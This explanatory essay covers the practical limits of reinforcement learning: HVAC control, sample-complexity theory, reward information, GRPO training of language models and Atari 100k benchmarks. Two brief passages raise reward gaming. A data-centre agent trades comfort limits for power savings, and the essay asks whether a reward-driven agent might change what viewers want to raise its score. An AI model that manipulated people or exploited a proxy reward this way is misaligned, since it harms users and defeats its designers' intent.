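# Why Reinforcement Learning Struggles in Real-World Settings, and What Solving Its Practical Problems Would Leave Unsolved

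## What reinforcement learning is and what a real setting lacks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to act by trial and error. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards the actions that bring more reward over time. Nobody has to tell it which action was right. The method produced AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and GT Sophy, which beat professional players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Engineers have also tried it on robots, online advertising, health apps, ride-hailing and the heating of buildings. The best-known results come from games and simulators, and the method has been less successful elsewhere.

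Heating is a good example because the task is familiar and the work on it goes back to 1998, when researchers first tried to control a building with reinforcement learning.

### The parts of the problem

The agent is the system that observes, acts and is trained on reward. Here it is the software that sets the heating. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the boiler, the walls, the weather and the people in the building. At each decision, the agent reads the state of the building and picks an action. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that controls a small simulated office. HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The agent received 20 readings, including indoor and outdoor temperature, humidity, sunshine, the hour and the number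 of people present. Its action was a pair of thermostat settings, one between 15 and 22.5 °C for heating and one between 22.5 and 30 °C for cooling. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose the settings from the readings, and training changes that rule.

The reward has to squeeze everything the building's owner cares about into one number. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give a typical form, which in words is

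$$r_t = -\,[\,w_E \times \text{cost of energy} \;+\; w_C \times \text{degrees outside the comfort range}\,]$$

where $w_E$ and $w_C$ are weights that the designer picks. Both terms are costs, hence the minus sign, and the best possible score is zero. Suppose that in one quarter of an hour the heating costs 1 euro and one room sits 1.5 degrees too cold. With both weights at 1 the reward is −2.5. With the comfort weight at 4 it is −7, and the agent will learn to burn more fuel. Training pushes up the formula exactly as written, so the choice of weights matters a great deal. When Manjavacas and colleagues trained agents to cool a simulated data centre, with power and comfort weighted equally, one of them saved a lot of power by letting the rooms run close to the upper temperature limit, and it broke the limits more as a result. An operator with expensive servers might not have wanted that trade.

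A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of such a task. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A building satisfies this only roughly, because a sensor in the air doesn't measure how much heat the walls still hold from last night. Designers get closer by adding recent history to the state. For instance, the agent in *Towards Optimal District Heating Temperature Control in China with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) made a decision every hour using the past 24 hours of readings.

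What the agent is trained to increase is the total of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. The agent's effective horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For a controller that decides every 15 minutes, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives 100 steps, or 25 hours, and $\gamma = 0.95$ gives 20 steps, or five hours. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the assumed chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

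A value function is the expected total of future reward from a state, written $V(s)$, or from a state and an action, written $Q(s,a)$, given a policy for what follows. In an invented example, an office is cold and empty at six in the morning. Heating it now gives a reward of −3. Waiting brings no penalty until the staff arrive at eight, eight decisions later, when the cold rooms give a reward of −4, and everything else is equal. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of waiting is $-4 \times 0.99^8$, or about −3.7, so heating is better. With $\gamma = 0.95$, waiting is worth about −2.7, so the best policy leaves the building cold. With $\gamma = 0$, the controller never preheats, because fuel costs money now and the complaints come later. The same building and reward formula can therefore produce quite different behaviour depending on $\gamma$, which most owners would never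 think to ask about.

The agent starts without these values and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms, it corrects its estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next action. Modern systems replace the table of values with a neural network, an approach called deep reinforcement learning.

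### Learning from reward and learning from labels

Most machine learning in everyday use is supervised, meaning that it learns from examples that include the right answer. To build a heating controller this way, an engineer would collect thousands of sensor readings, write the correct thermostat setting beside each, and train a program to reproduce the settings.

A reward carries much less information than a label. If the agent chooses 19 °C and receives −2.5, it learns something about 19 °C but not what reward 21 °C would have brought. It also can't tell from the reward alone whether the penalty came from its last action or from a decision four hours earlier that let the walls go cold.

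The agent's actions also determine what data it gets next, whereas in ordinary supervised training a wrong prediction doesn't change the data set. A heating agent that never preheats never records a morning in a warm building, so it has no data showing that preheating helps. To discover better actions, it must sometimes try ones that look worse than the best it has found. The simplest method is to pick the apparently best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. If the agent set an office thermostat every 15 minutes and chose randomly one time in ten, the office would get about ten random settings a day.

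Algorithms differ in which data they can use. On-policy methods learn about the current policy from data that policy has just collected, so they need new data after each update. Off-policy methods learn about one policy from data collected by another, such as an older version of the agent or a human operator. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report one comparison on a simulated data centre in which an off-policy algorithm stabilised after roughly a tenth of the data that the on-policy ones needed. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of past behaviour, such as three years of a building's logs, with no new interaction. Algorithms also differ in whether they learn to predict how the environment will respond. Model-free methods learn a policy or a value function directly from experience, while model-based methods first learn to make these predictions and then use them to choose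 actions.

### What a simulator supplies

Manjavacas and colleagues trained their agents in EnergyPlus, a widely used program that simulates how a building heats and cools. A controller that decides every 15 minutes makes 35,040 decisions a year. Each training run covered 20 simulated years, or about 700,000 decisions, on a rented machine with eight virtual processors. In an actual office, the same run would take 20 years. Ten million decisions, which is not unusually many for a simulated benchmark, would take about 285 years.

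That figure applies when someone trains an agent in a building as they would in simulation, but other methods need less experience. In *Experimental analysis of data-driven control for a building heating system*, Costanzo, Iacovella and colleagues (2015) combined a stored batch of data with a model of the building and came within 90% of the mathematical optimum after about 20 days. Those days were simulated, however, and the test in a real building was only qualitative. Manjavacas and colleagues cite a range of 20 to 50 days for reaching an acceptable policy and consider even that impractical for an agent already controlling a working building.

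Besides making repetition easy, a simulator can be reset. Every training year can start from the same first of January, so the agent can face the same cold snap again and try something else. A real building can't be reset this way. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on what should happen to agents after release, includes the ability to reset among the MDP assumptions that rarely hold in use.

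Mistakes in a simulator hurt nobody, but a random temperature setting in an occupied office can leave people cold, and mistakes in other fields can do more harm. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about systems that act on people, such as phone apps that send health prompts. A run of badly chosen prompts can lead a user to delete the app, which also ends the supply of data from that user.

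A simulator's dynamics stay fixed unless somebody changes them, but a real building's dynamics change as equipment ages, tenants move out, or a new tower next door blocks the afternoon sun.

Finally, the simulator gives the agent a known reward. The designer has written the formula, and the program supplies every temperature and power reading exactly. A real building has a few sensors of varying quality, and nobody measures comfort itself, so the designer uses a temperature range instead. A measurable substitute for what the designer wants, such as this range or clicks on a website, is called a proxy reward.

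Gazi and colleagues attribute the successes of deep reinforcement learning to two conditions that match much of this list. The agent could interact at length with its target environment or a faithful simulator, and the environment hardly changed afterwards. Gran Turismo met both conditions about as well as any environment could, because the game is itself a simulator and the agent practised in the same world where it later raced.

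Even with a simulator, though, an agent may not beat a simple rule. In the simulated office, Manjavacas and colleagues compared three leading algorithms with a hand-written rule that held one pair of thermostat settings from June to September and another for the rest of the year. The rule earned more reward than all three algorithms in each of the three climates they tried. In the data centre, one of the algorithms beat the conventional controller. An agent can also succeed without a perfect simulator. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a trial in which engineers trained an agent on a much simplified thermal model and then ran it in the real building for a two-month cooling season. It kept indoor temperatures 68% closer to target than the best rule-based controller did, on that study's measure, and used no more energy. One building over two months is thin evidence, but it shows that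 an agent trained on a simplified model can work in a real building.

### Two meanings of "deployed"

A company that says it has deployed reinforcement learning may have trained a policy, frozen it and shipped it in a product, or it may run a system that keeps learning in use from the rewards its customers generate. AlphaGo and GT Sophy both competed with frozen policies. Behdin and colleagues call this practice train-then-fix, and their objection to it concerns changing environments. Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, introduced a system of the second kind in 2021 to match drivers with riders, and it updated its estimates from the outcomes of real trips.

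Frozen and learning policies both respond to what happens, so they are easy to confuse. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from Berkeley, explains the difference with thermostats. An ordinary thermostat reacts to the temperature all day by a fixed rule that an engineer chose. A learning thermostat also adjusts its rule according to how well it has worked, for example by starting the furnace earlier. Like the ordinary thermostat, a heating agent with a frozen neural network follows a fixed rule, however complicated the network is.

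Some systems fall between those that learn in use and those that are frozen. Cursor Tab is a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit. Its maker collects reactions to the suggestions, trains on them and releases a new version, in a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours. Each version is fixed while it runs, so this could be called very frequent retraining, but for most purposes the tool behaves like a system that learns in use. A product retrained once a year is much closer to a frozen system.

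A product that stops learning at release needs its experience beforehand, which may come from a simulator or logs, and it is vulnerable if the world later drifts away from its training data. A system that keeps learning in use can adapt to that drift, but it explores on real customers, and its maker has to trust software that rewrites its own decision rule. The claims that reinforcement learning is already everywhere and that it has barely left the laboratory may both be right, about different kinds of deployment.

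### Three obstacles and a question about incentives

Some years ago, Wang and Hong reviewed research on reinforcement learning for building control. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that only 11% of the studies in that review had applied the method in a real building. Wang and Hong blamed training that takes too much time and data, control that is not secure and robust enough, and poor transfer to new conditions. These problems overlap with the three obstacles people most often raise against reinforcement learning in general, though Wang and Hong's second problem is broader than the second of those obstacles.

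The first obstacle is sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs to find a policy within a stated distance of the best one. Real settings often can't supply that much. Instability means that training diverges, collapses or produces widely varying results. Brittleness means that the agent performs worse when the environment differs from the one it was trained in.

A behaviour is incentivised when performing it would raise the measured reward. If the reward is something like minutes of video watched, an agent may be able to raise it by changing what viewers want. If researchers overcame all three obstacles, would anything stop such an agent from changing people, or its own behaviour, to raise its reward?

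## Why learning from reward takes so much experience

The sample complexity of a class of MDPs is the smallest number of steps of experience with which a single algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for any MDP in the class. A policy is near-optimal if its value is within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's from every starting state. The algorithm is allowed to fail on each MDP with probability at most $\delta$, for example 5%, because any agent can happen to get unrepresentative experience.

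Learning from reward takes a lot of experience for three reasons. An agent has to find rewarding behaviour before it can learn from it, it has to work out which of its earlier actions brought the reward, and each reward carries little information. An imaginary lock illustrates all three.

### Finding the reward

An agent has to open a lock that has two buttons and opens after the right sequence of 20 presses. One wrong press jams the lock until the next attempt. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so an agent that presses at random needs about a million attempts on average to open the lock once. With 30 presses it would need about a billion.

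Mixing in occasional random actions doesn't help here. Until the lock first opens, the agent has received only rewards of zero, so neither button looks better than the other.

An agent can do far better if it keeps track of what it has tried. In directed exploration, it counts how often it has taken each action in each state and favours the ones it has rarely taken. R-max, for example, assumes that each of these actions leads to the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it enough times. Suppose the agent can see how many correct presses it has made and whether the lock has jammed. Each of the 20 positions has only one wrong button, which the agent never needs to press there more than once, so it fails at most 20 times and opens the lock by the 21st attempt.

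This works because the MDP is small, with 20 positions and a jammed state. If the agent can't see whether the lock has jammed, it can't tell a good start from a bad one, so it has to try whole sequences one by one. That takes about 500,000 attempts on average, even if it never repeats a sequence. Randomness also increases the number of attempts needed, because a single try no longer shows what an action does. Even then, directed exploration needs only a manageable number of steps when there are few states. But in a large MDP, most of the states an agent meets are new to it, so its visit counts are nearly all zero.

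### Assigning credit over a long horizon

After opening the lock once, the agent still has to learn the sequence. Basic Q-learning corrects only one estimate per step, so after the first success only the last press has a value above zero. The 19th correct press gets a value above zero only when the agent next reaches the 20th position, which takes about $2^{19}$ more attempts. The 18th press then takes another $2^{18}$, and so on. Learning the whole sequence this way takes about two million attempts in all, twice as many as the first success took. An agent that stores the successful attempt and repeats its updates from the last press back to the first can learn the sequence immediately.

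Most tasks are also noisy. Suppose a heating agent makes 100 decisions in an episode, and choosing the better of two options for one of them raises the total reward by 0.1. Weather and occupants add independent random variation to the reward at each step, with a standard deviation of 1, so the total has a standard deviation of 10. If the agent compares the two options by total reward, it needs about 20,000 episodes of each before the standard error of the comparison falls to 0.1. With one-step episodes and the same noise per step, it would need only about 200 of each, and each episode would have one step instead of 100.

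A value function reduces the experience an agent needs by letting it judge an action by the estimated value of the next state, without waiting for the episode to end. But the agent has to learn those estimates too, and they can diverge during training.

Some designers avoid the problem by shortening the horizon. An MDP with a horizon of one decision is called a contextual bandit, and Gazi and colleagues describe it as common enough to have its own notation. The agent still reads the state before acting, and it learns faster, but like the heating controller with a discount factor of 0, it ignores any effect of its action on later states.

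### How many samples theory requires

Theorists often separate these costs from the cost of exploration by letting the algorithm sample any state and action at will, as if a simulator could start from anywhere. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied this case with rewards between 0 and 1. They found that the number of samples needed to estimate the best achievable values is of order

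$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions, and there is also a logarithmic factor. A simple method achieves this. It samples every action in every state equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the counts, and solves the resulting MDP.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100, so an error of 1% of the maximum means $\varepsilon = 1$. The formula gives $10^4 \times 10^6 / 1$, or $10^{10}$ samples, which the 15-minute building controller would take about 285,000 years to collect. This figure leaves out constants and logarithms. With the constants in Azar and colleagues' theorem and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires about $10^{13}$ samples, although constants in such proofs are usually much larger than they need to be.

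With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest value is 10 and a 1% error is 0.1, so the formula gives $10^4 \times 10^3 / 0.01$, or $10^9$ samples. The horizon is ten times shorter, but the count is only ten times smaller despite the cube in the formula, because the permitted error is a share of the maximum value, which shrinks with the horizon. If the permitted error stayed at 1, the shorter horizon would need a thousand times fewer samples.

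The cube comes from how errors build up. If the effective horizon is $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and the algorithm takes $n$ samples of each action in each state, its estimate of the average value of the next state is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that value. Values can be as large as $H$, so the cautious assumption is $\sigma = H$. Adding up the errors over $H$ steps then gives a total error of $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, and reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples. That was roughly the best known guarantee before 2012. Azar and colleagues showed that $\sigma$ can't be that large at every step, because the variances of the individual steps have to add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2$. The typical variance per step is therefore about $H$, which makes $\sigma$ about $\sqrt{H}$. The total error falls to $H^{1.5}/\sqrt{n}$,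 and the number of samples needed falls to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

They also gave a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm could do substantially better on every MDP of that size. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the lower bound's proof in the expanded 2013 version and supply a new proof for algorithms that decide in advance how often to sample each action. They also show that the simple method finds both a near-optimal policy and good value estimates at the same rate for any meaningful error. This settles the number of samples needed, up to a constant factor, for this kind of sampling. For algorithms that choose their samples as they go, the lower bound they cite has a slightly smaller logarithm and the same cubic factor.

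Zurek and Chen also study agents judged on average reward per step, with no discounting. The number of samples needed is then of order $SAD/\varepsilon^2$, where $D$ is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to travel between. The worst-case number of samples is therefore higher in an environment where recovering from a bad state takes a long time.

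These are worst-case bounds, so a given task with 1,000 states won't necessarily need ten billion samples. The worst cases are also rather special. In the MDPs that Azar and colleagues built for their lower bound, the intermediate states mostly lead back to themselves, so a small error in one probability carries through many steps. The lock is much easier for its size because it has no randomness, so one sample of each button at each position is enough. Many real tasks also have regularities that the formula ignores, such as the similar effects of thermostat settings of 19 °C and 19.5 °C. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) is part of a line of research that replaces worst-case bounds with bounds for the particular MDP. A real task can also be harder than the formula suggests, because a real agent can't freely choose which state to sample. The bounds give good reason to expect the number of samples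 to rise with the horizon and the precision required, but they are a poor way to predict that number for any one project.

### Why a good representation may not be enough

The formula is also useless for most practical problems as it stands, because it counts each state separately. The simulated office controller from the previous section had 20 readings. If each could take only ten values, there would be $10^{20}$ states. An agent there has to generalise from states it has seen to states it hasn't.

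The usual way is through a representation, a list of $d$ features computed from the state and action. In the simplest case, the value is a weighted sum of the features, so with 100 features there are only 100 weights to learn. In supervised learning, hundreds or thousands of samples are generally enough for that. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) showed that reinforcement learning can require far more. Even if a weighted sum of the features approximates the values of every policy, the agent may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon $H$, which is now the number of steps in an episode. This happens once the approximation error reaches the order of $\sqrt{H/d}$. For 20 steps and 2,000 features, that is about 0.1, on a scale where the largest total reward is 1.

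The version of the lock that doesn't show when it has jammed helps to explain why. It has about a million possible endings, one for each sequence, and only one is rewarded. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the designer can give each ending its own direction as its features. If the weights equal the direction of the winning ending, the weighted sum is 1 for that ending and close to 0 for all the others. The representation is therefore good in the sense that suitable weights exist. But a failed attempt returns 0, which is about what the agent would expect from that ending whichever of the other endings were the winner. Each failure therefore rules out one sequence and gives the agent almost no information about the rest.

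Knowing how the lock works doesn't help either, because the agent can know exactly which presses lead to which ending and still not know which ending has the reward. Du and colleagues proved their results for agents that know all the transitions, so the difficulty isn't exploration in the ordinary sense. They attribute it to the agent not knowing which states its data should come from. If somebody fixed the distribution of those states in advance, the same features would allow efficient learning.

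A perfect representation, in which a weighted sum of $d$ features gives the optimal values exactly, guarantees learning from little experience in a fully deterministic MDP, but not in a noisy one. In the deterministic case, every observation gives an exact equation for the weights, and $d$ independent equations determine them. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that the agent then needs to act suboptimally in at most $d$ episodes. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) presents MDPs that have such a representation and whose only randomness is in the final reward. At the last stage, the difference between the best action and the others is exponentially small, so the noise hides it. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with either the number of features or the horizon, whichever gives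 the smaller number, even with a simulator that can start from any state.

Efficient learning returns if the problem has more structure. Weisz and colleagues and Du and colleagues list several sufficient conditions, besides determinism with a perfect representation:

- **The values of all policies fit the features.** If the fit is exact or very close, and a simulator is available, the agent can evaluate its current policy from a moderate number of samples, improve it and repeat. A fit for the optimal policy alone doesn't allow this.
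- **The transitions have low rank.** The probabilities of the next state, as well as the rewards, depend on the state and action only through a small number of features. What the agent learns about one state then applies to many others.
- **The Bellman rank is low.** This is roughly the number of independent ways in which value estimates can be wrong across the states that different policies reach. When it is small, the agent can find and correct its errors with moderate data.
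- **The agent starts in useful places.** If its starting states cover those that a good policy visits, it can improve gradually without having to find them by chance.

These conditions are hard to check in a real building or hospital, and some are quite demanding. But they suggest why prior data can help so much. One demonstration of the right sequence is enough to solve the lock, and Du and colleagues prove that learning from reward can take exponentially more experience than imitating an expert.

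### One bit per attempt

The lock's reward has only two possible values, as do many rewards in practice. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average at most

$$I(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, and about 0.08 bits at 1%. The essay *bits per sample*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares it with the information in a label that gives the correct answer, which is $-\log_2 p$. At a success rate of 1% the label is worth 6.6 bits, some 80 times as much. For the lock, learning the combination takes 20 bits, and the result of one random attempt carries about 0.00002 bits. Dividing one by the other gives about a million attempts again.

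The limit applies to the reward, but an agent may also learn from other things it sees. When the lock visibly jams, the agent learns which press was wrong, so 21 attempts can be enough. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) develops this idea into a general framework in which data efficiency depends on what information the agent seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains.

Training a language model with reinforcement learning is a clear example of learning from the final result alone. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Developers then often train it further with reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives when the answer is complete.

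In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that pretraining supplies up to 16 bits of information per token at first and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard mathematics problem may take more than 10,000 tokens and end in a single pass/fail result, which supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower. Ord adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit would raise those for reinforcement learning, and that a bit about success may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a web comment.

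The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason using rule-based rewards, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes as checks on the accuracy and format of the model's answers. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical report from the American AI company Thinking Machines, training took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That is 5.3 million attempts, which at one bit each carry about 0.7 megabytes of information, less than many photo files.

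If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small number of parameters should be able to store it all. Thinking Machines tested this by training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. Training only an add-on of 3 million parameters reached the same peak performance as training the whole model. The result fits the argument, though it doesn't measure how much information the model absorbed.

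Still, reinforcement learning on language models often works quickly. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that large gains can appear within as few as ten training steps. It suggests this happens because the few bits of information in the reward all concern success at the task, whereas most of what pretraining teaches has little to do with any one task. A strong pretrained model may need only a small change, so a few relevant bits are enough. An agent that starts from nothing has to learn everything from the reward, so the shortage of bits still slows it down. The post calls this explanation speculative, but the explanation accounts for both the speed of reinforcement learning on language models and the slowness of agents that learn video games from scratch, which the number of bits alone does not.

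### Learning from groups of attempts

A widely used method for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of answers, a checker gives each one a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where $G$ is the number of answers. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the advantages about 1.7 and −0.6. The group's mean takes the place of a learned value function, which, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024),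 would typically be a second network as large as the model itself.

This saves a lot of computing, but it leaves credit assignment crude. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that with a single reward at the end, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a model makes an error on line 3, notices it on line 40 and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the error along with the correction. Only other attempts in which the same error leads to failure can cancel that out. Rewards for intermediate steps would be more precise, but they require somebody to judge the steps.

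The method also learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. If all 16 answers fail, the mean is 0 and so is every advantage. At a success rate of 1%, this happens about 85% of the time ($0.99^{16}$), so the model has to write about 108 answers, on average, to get one group with any signal. At 0.1%, more than 98% of groups give no signal. Questions that the model always gets right also give none, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that the training signal is strongest at a success rate of 50%. The useful range is fairly wide, however. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups of eight mix successes and failures when the success rate is between 20% and 80%.

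This matters on hard questions. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) found that a model trained with ordinary GRPO, given 16 attempts at each problem in a difficult set, solved only about 35% of the problems at least once. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems for which the model gave no correct answer during training, and found that this share had a strong negative correlation with performance (−0.86). Some of that correlation is expected in any case, because a weaker model fails more often.

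*Selective Rollout* (2026) describes two ways to avoid wasting effort on such groups. DAPO discards them after the model has written all the answers, while GRESO uses earlier results to predict which questions to skip. Neither helps the model solve the questions it always fails. The method in *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the opening part of a known solution and lets it finish. In the lock example, an agent that starts after 15 correct presses has only 32 sequences left to try. But the method needs a known solution, which a developer may not have for the problems that matter most.

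A graded reward is another option. In a word-categorisation task, *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) compared a strict right-or-wrong reward with one based on how close the answer's meaning was to a reference. The strict reward stayed near zero for 100,000 episodes, while the graded one rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. These scores measure similarity, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the answers were correct. The graded reward gave the model something to learn from at the start, but it trained the model to score well on similarity, which is a proxy for correctness.

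## How far the need for experience has been cut

Irpan (2018) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that Rainbow, then a leading agent for Atari video games, needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to reach a human-level median score across 57 games. The older agent DQN did not reach that level in 200 million frames, or 39 days of play. Simulated robots took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn to move, even though they received the exact position and speed of every joint and didn't have to interpret images. Irpan considered this orders of magnitude too much for practical use.

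Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that newer methods had dealt with most of Irpan's complaints, including this one. However, he judged whether the method works by whether training consistently finds a good solution, and he partly credited the improvement to learning in parallel on a huge scale. Running a thousand simulators at once shortens the wait, but the agent still uses as much experience, and an agent learning in a real office building has only that one building to collect it from.

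### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k is the usual test of learning from little experience. An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so this is 111 minutes of play, roughly the practice time that the professional tester had before setting the human scores. Researchers put the games on one scale with

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

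which gives 0 for random play and 1 for the human tester. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human earned 30.5, so an agent with 400 points has a normalised score of about 13.8.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human on both mean and median score. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, and *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the agent of the same name. The scores below come from the *EfficientZero V2* paper, and the last column counts the games in which the agent at least equalled the human.

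| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2 of 26 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.95 | 1.09 | 14 of 26 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 9 of 25 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 of 26 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 of 26 |

High scores in a few games inflate the means. Breakout and Demon Attack alone account for about two-fifths of EfficientZero V2's mean. The same agent reached less than 5% of the human level in Seaquest, and it scored zero, the same as random play, in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road.

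Progress on this test has slowed since 2024. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the record holder, and *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) lists two recent agents with mean scores of about 1.6, each of which outscores the human in 13 games. *NASDAQ* (2026) gives DreamerV3 a mean of 1.25. Published figures for the same agent therefore differ somewhat, but not enough to change the ranking of the top agents.

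Rainbow's 83 hours and the two hours of Atari 100k are not directly comparable, because Rainbow's figure covers 57 games and Atari 100k leaves out many of the harder ones. Schwarzer and colleagues also ran BBF on 55 games, with a setting that sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of the one it chose. In that test, BBF needed a million decisions, or 18.5 hours, to match what Rainbow achieved with 20 million, a twentyfold reduction.

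### How agents get more from each hour

EfficientZero learns a world model that predicts what will happen next in the game. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers that represents the state. Another takes this state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. Before each move, the agent tries out sequences of actions in the model, follows the promising ones further and picks the best first move. It then trains its policy to prefer that move without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses. The search and the policy training take no additional game time.

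A world model also gets more feedback from each step. The reward is a single number, often zero, while the next screen, once compressed, provides at least a few hundred numbers to compare with the prediction. MuZero, the agent that Ye and colleagues started from, trained its model only on rewards, values and policies. With two hours of play, it reached a mean score of 0.56, compared with 1.94 for EfficientZero. Predicting the next state was one of three changes, so the whole difference can't be attributed to it alone.

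Predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, five in a row are all right 77% of the time, and 15 in a row 46% of the time. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, which Wang and colleagues suspect is too long. EfficientZero reduces the problem by predicting the total reward over the next few steps. In Pong, for example, it is hard to predict the frame in which a player will lose the point, but easy to see that the ball will get past a paddle that isn't moving.

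BBF learns values much as Q-learning does, without planning in a world model. It reduces the experience it needs through replay, storing each step and training on it repeatedly. DQN updated its network once every four decisions, while BBF does so eight times per decision, or 800,000 times in two hours of play. With so much repetition, a network tends to fit its earliest experience too closely and then has trouble learning from what comes later. BBF therefore resets the last layers of its network to random values every 40,000 updates and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values. The stored experience is kept, so the agent can train on it again. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, warn that heavy reuse can also amplify errors in the value estimates.

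*Reinforcement Learning* ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, ahead of replay and resets. But size helps only in combination with the other ingredients. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of the agent that BBF is based on, its performance collapsed. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, found that widening BBF's own network further also lowered its score. They measured the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of all results, and used only two updates per decision to save computing. BBF scored 0.84 with 39 million parameters and 0.72 with about 210 million. An agent that averaged the value estimates of five separate networks of the original size scored 0.96. Averaging cancels some of the noise in the estimates, which matters most when there is little data. The gain is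 modest, though, and the five networks beat the single one in only 15 of the 26 games.

### What the savings cost

All these methods replace experience with computation. BBF takes ten hours on half of a data-centre GPU to learn one game from less than two hours of play. EfficientZero takes 8.5 hours but needs four GPUs and about 512 processor cores. The five networks of Feigenbaum and colleagues used eight times as much GPU time as a single network. Some world models need far more computation. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, IRIS, an agent that practises inside its own world model, takes a week on half of a data-centre GPU and still scores lower than BBF.

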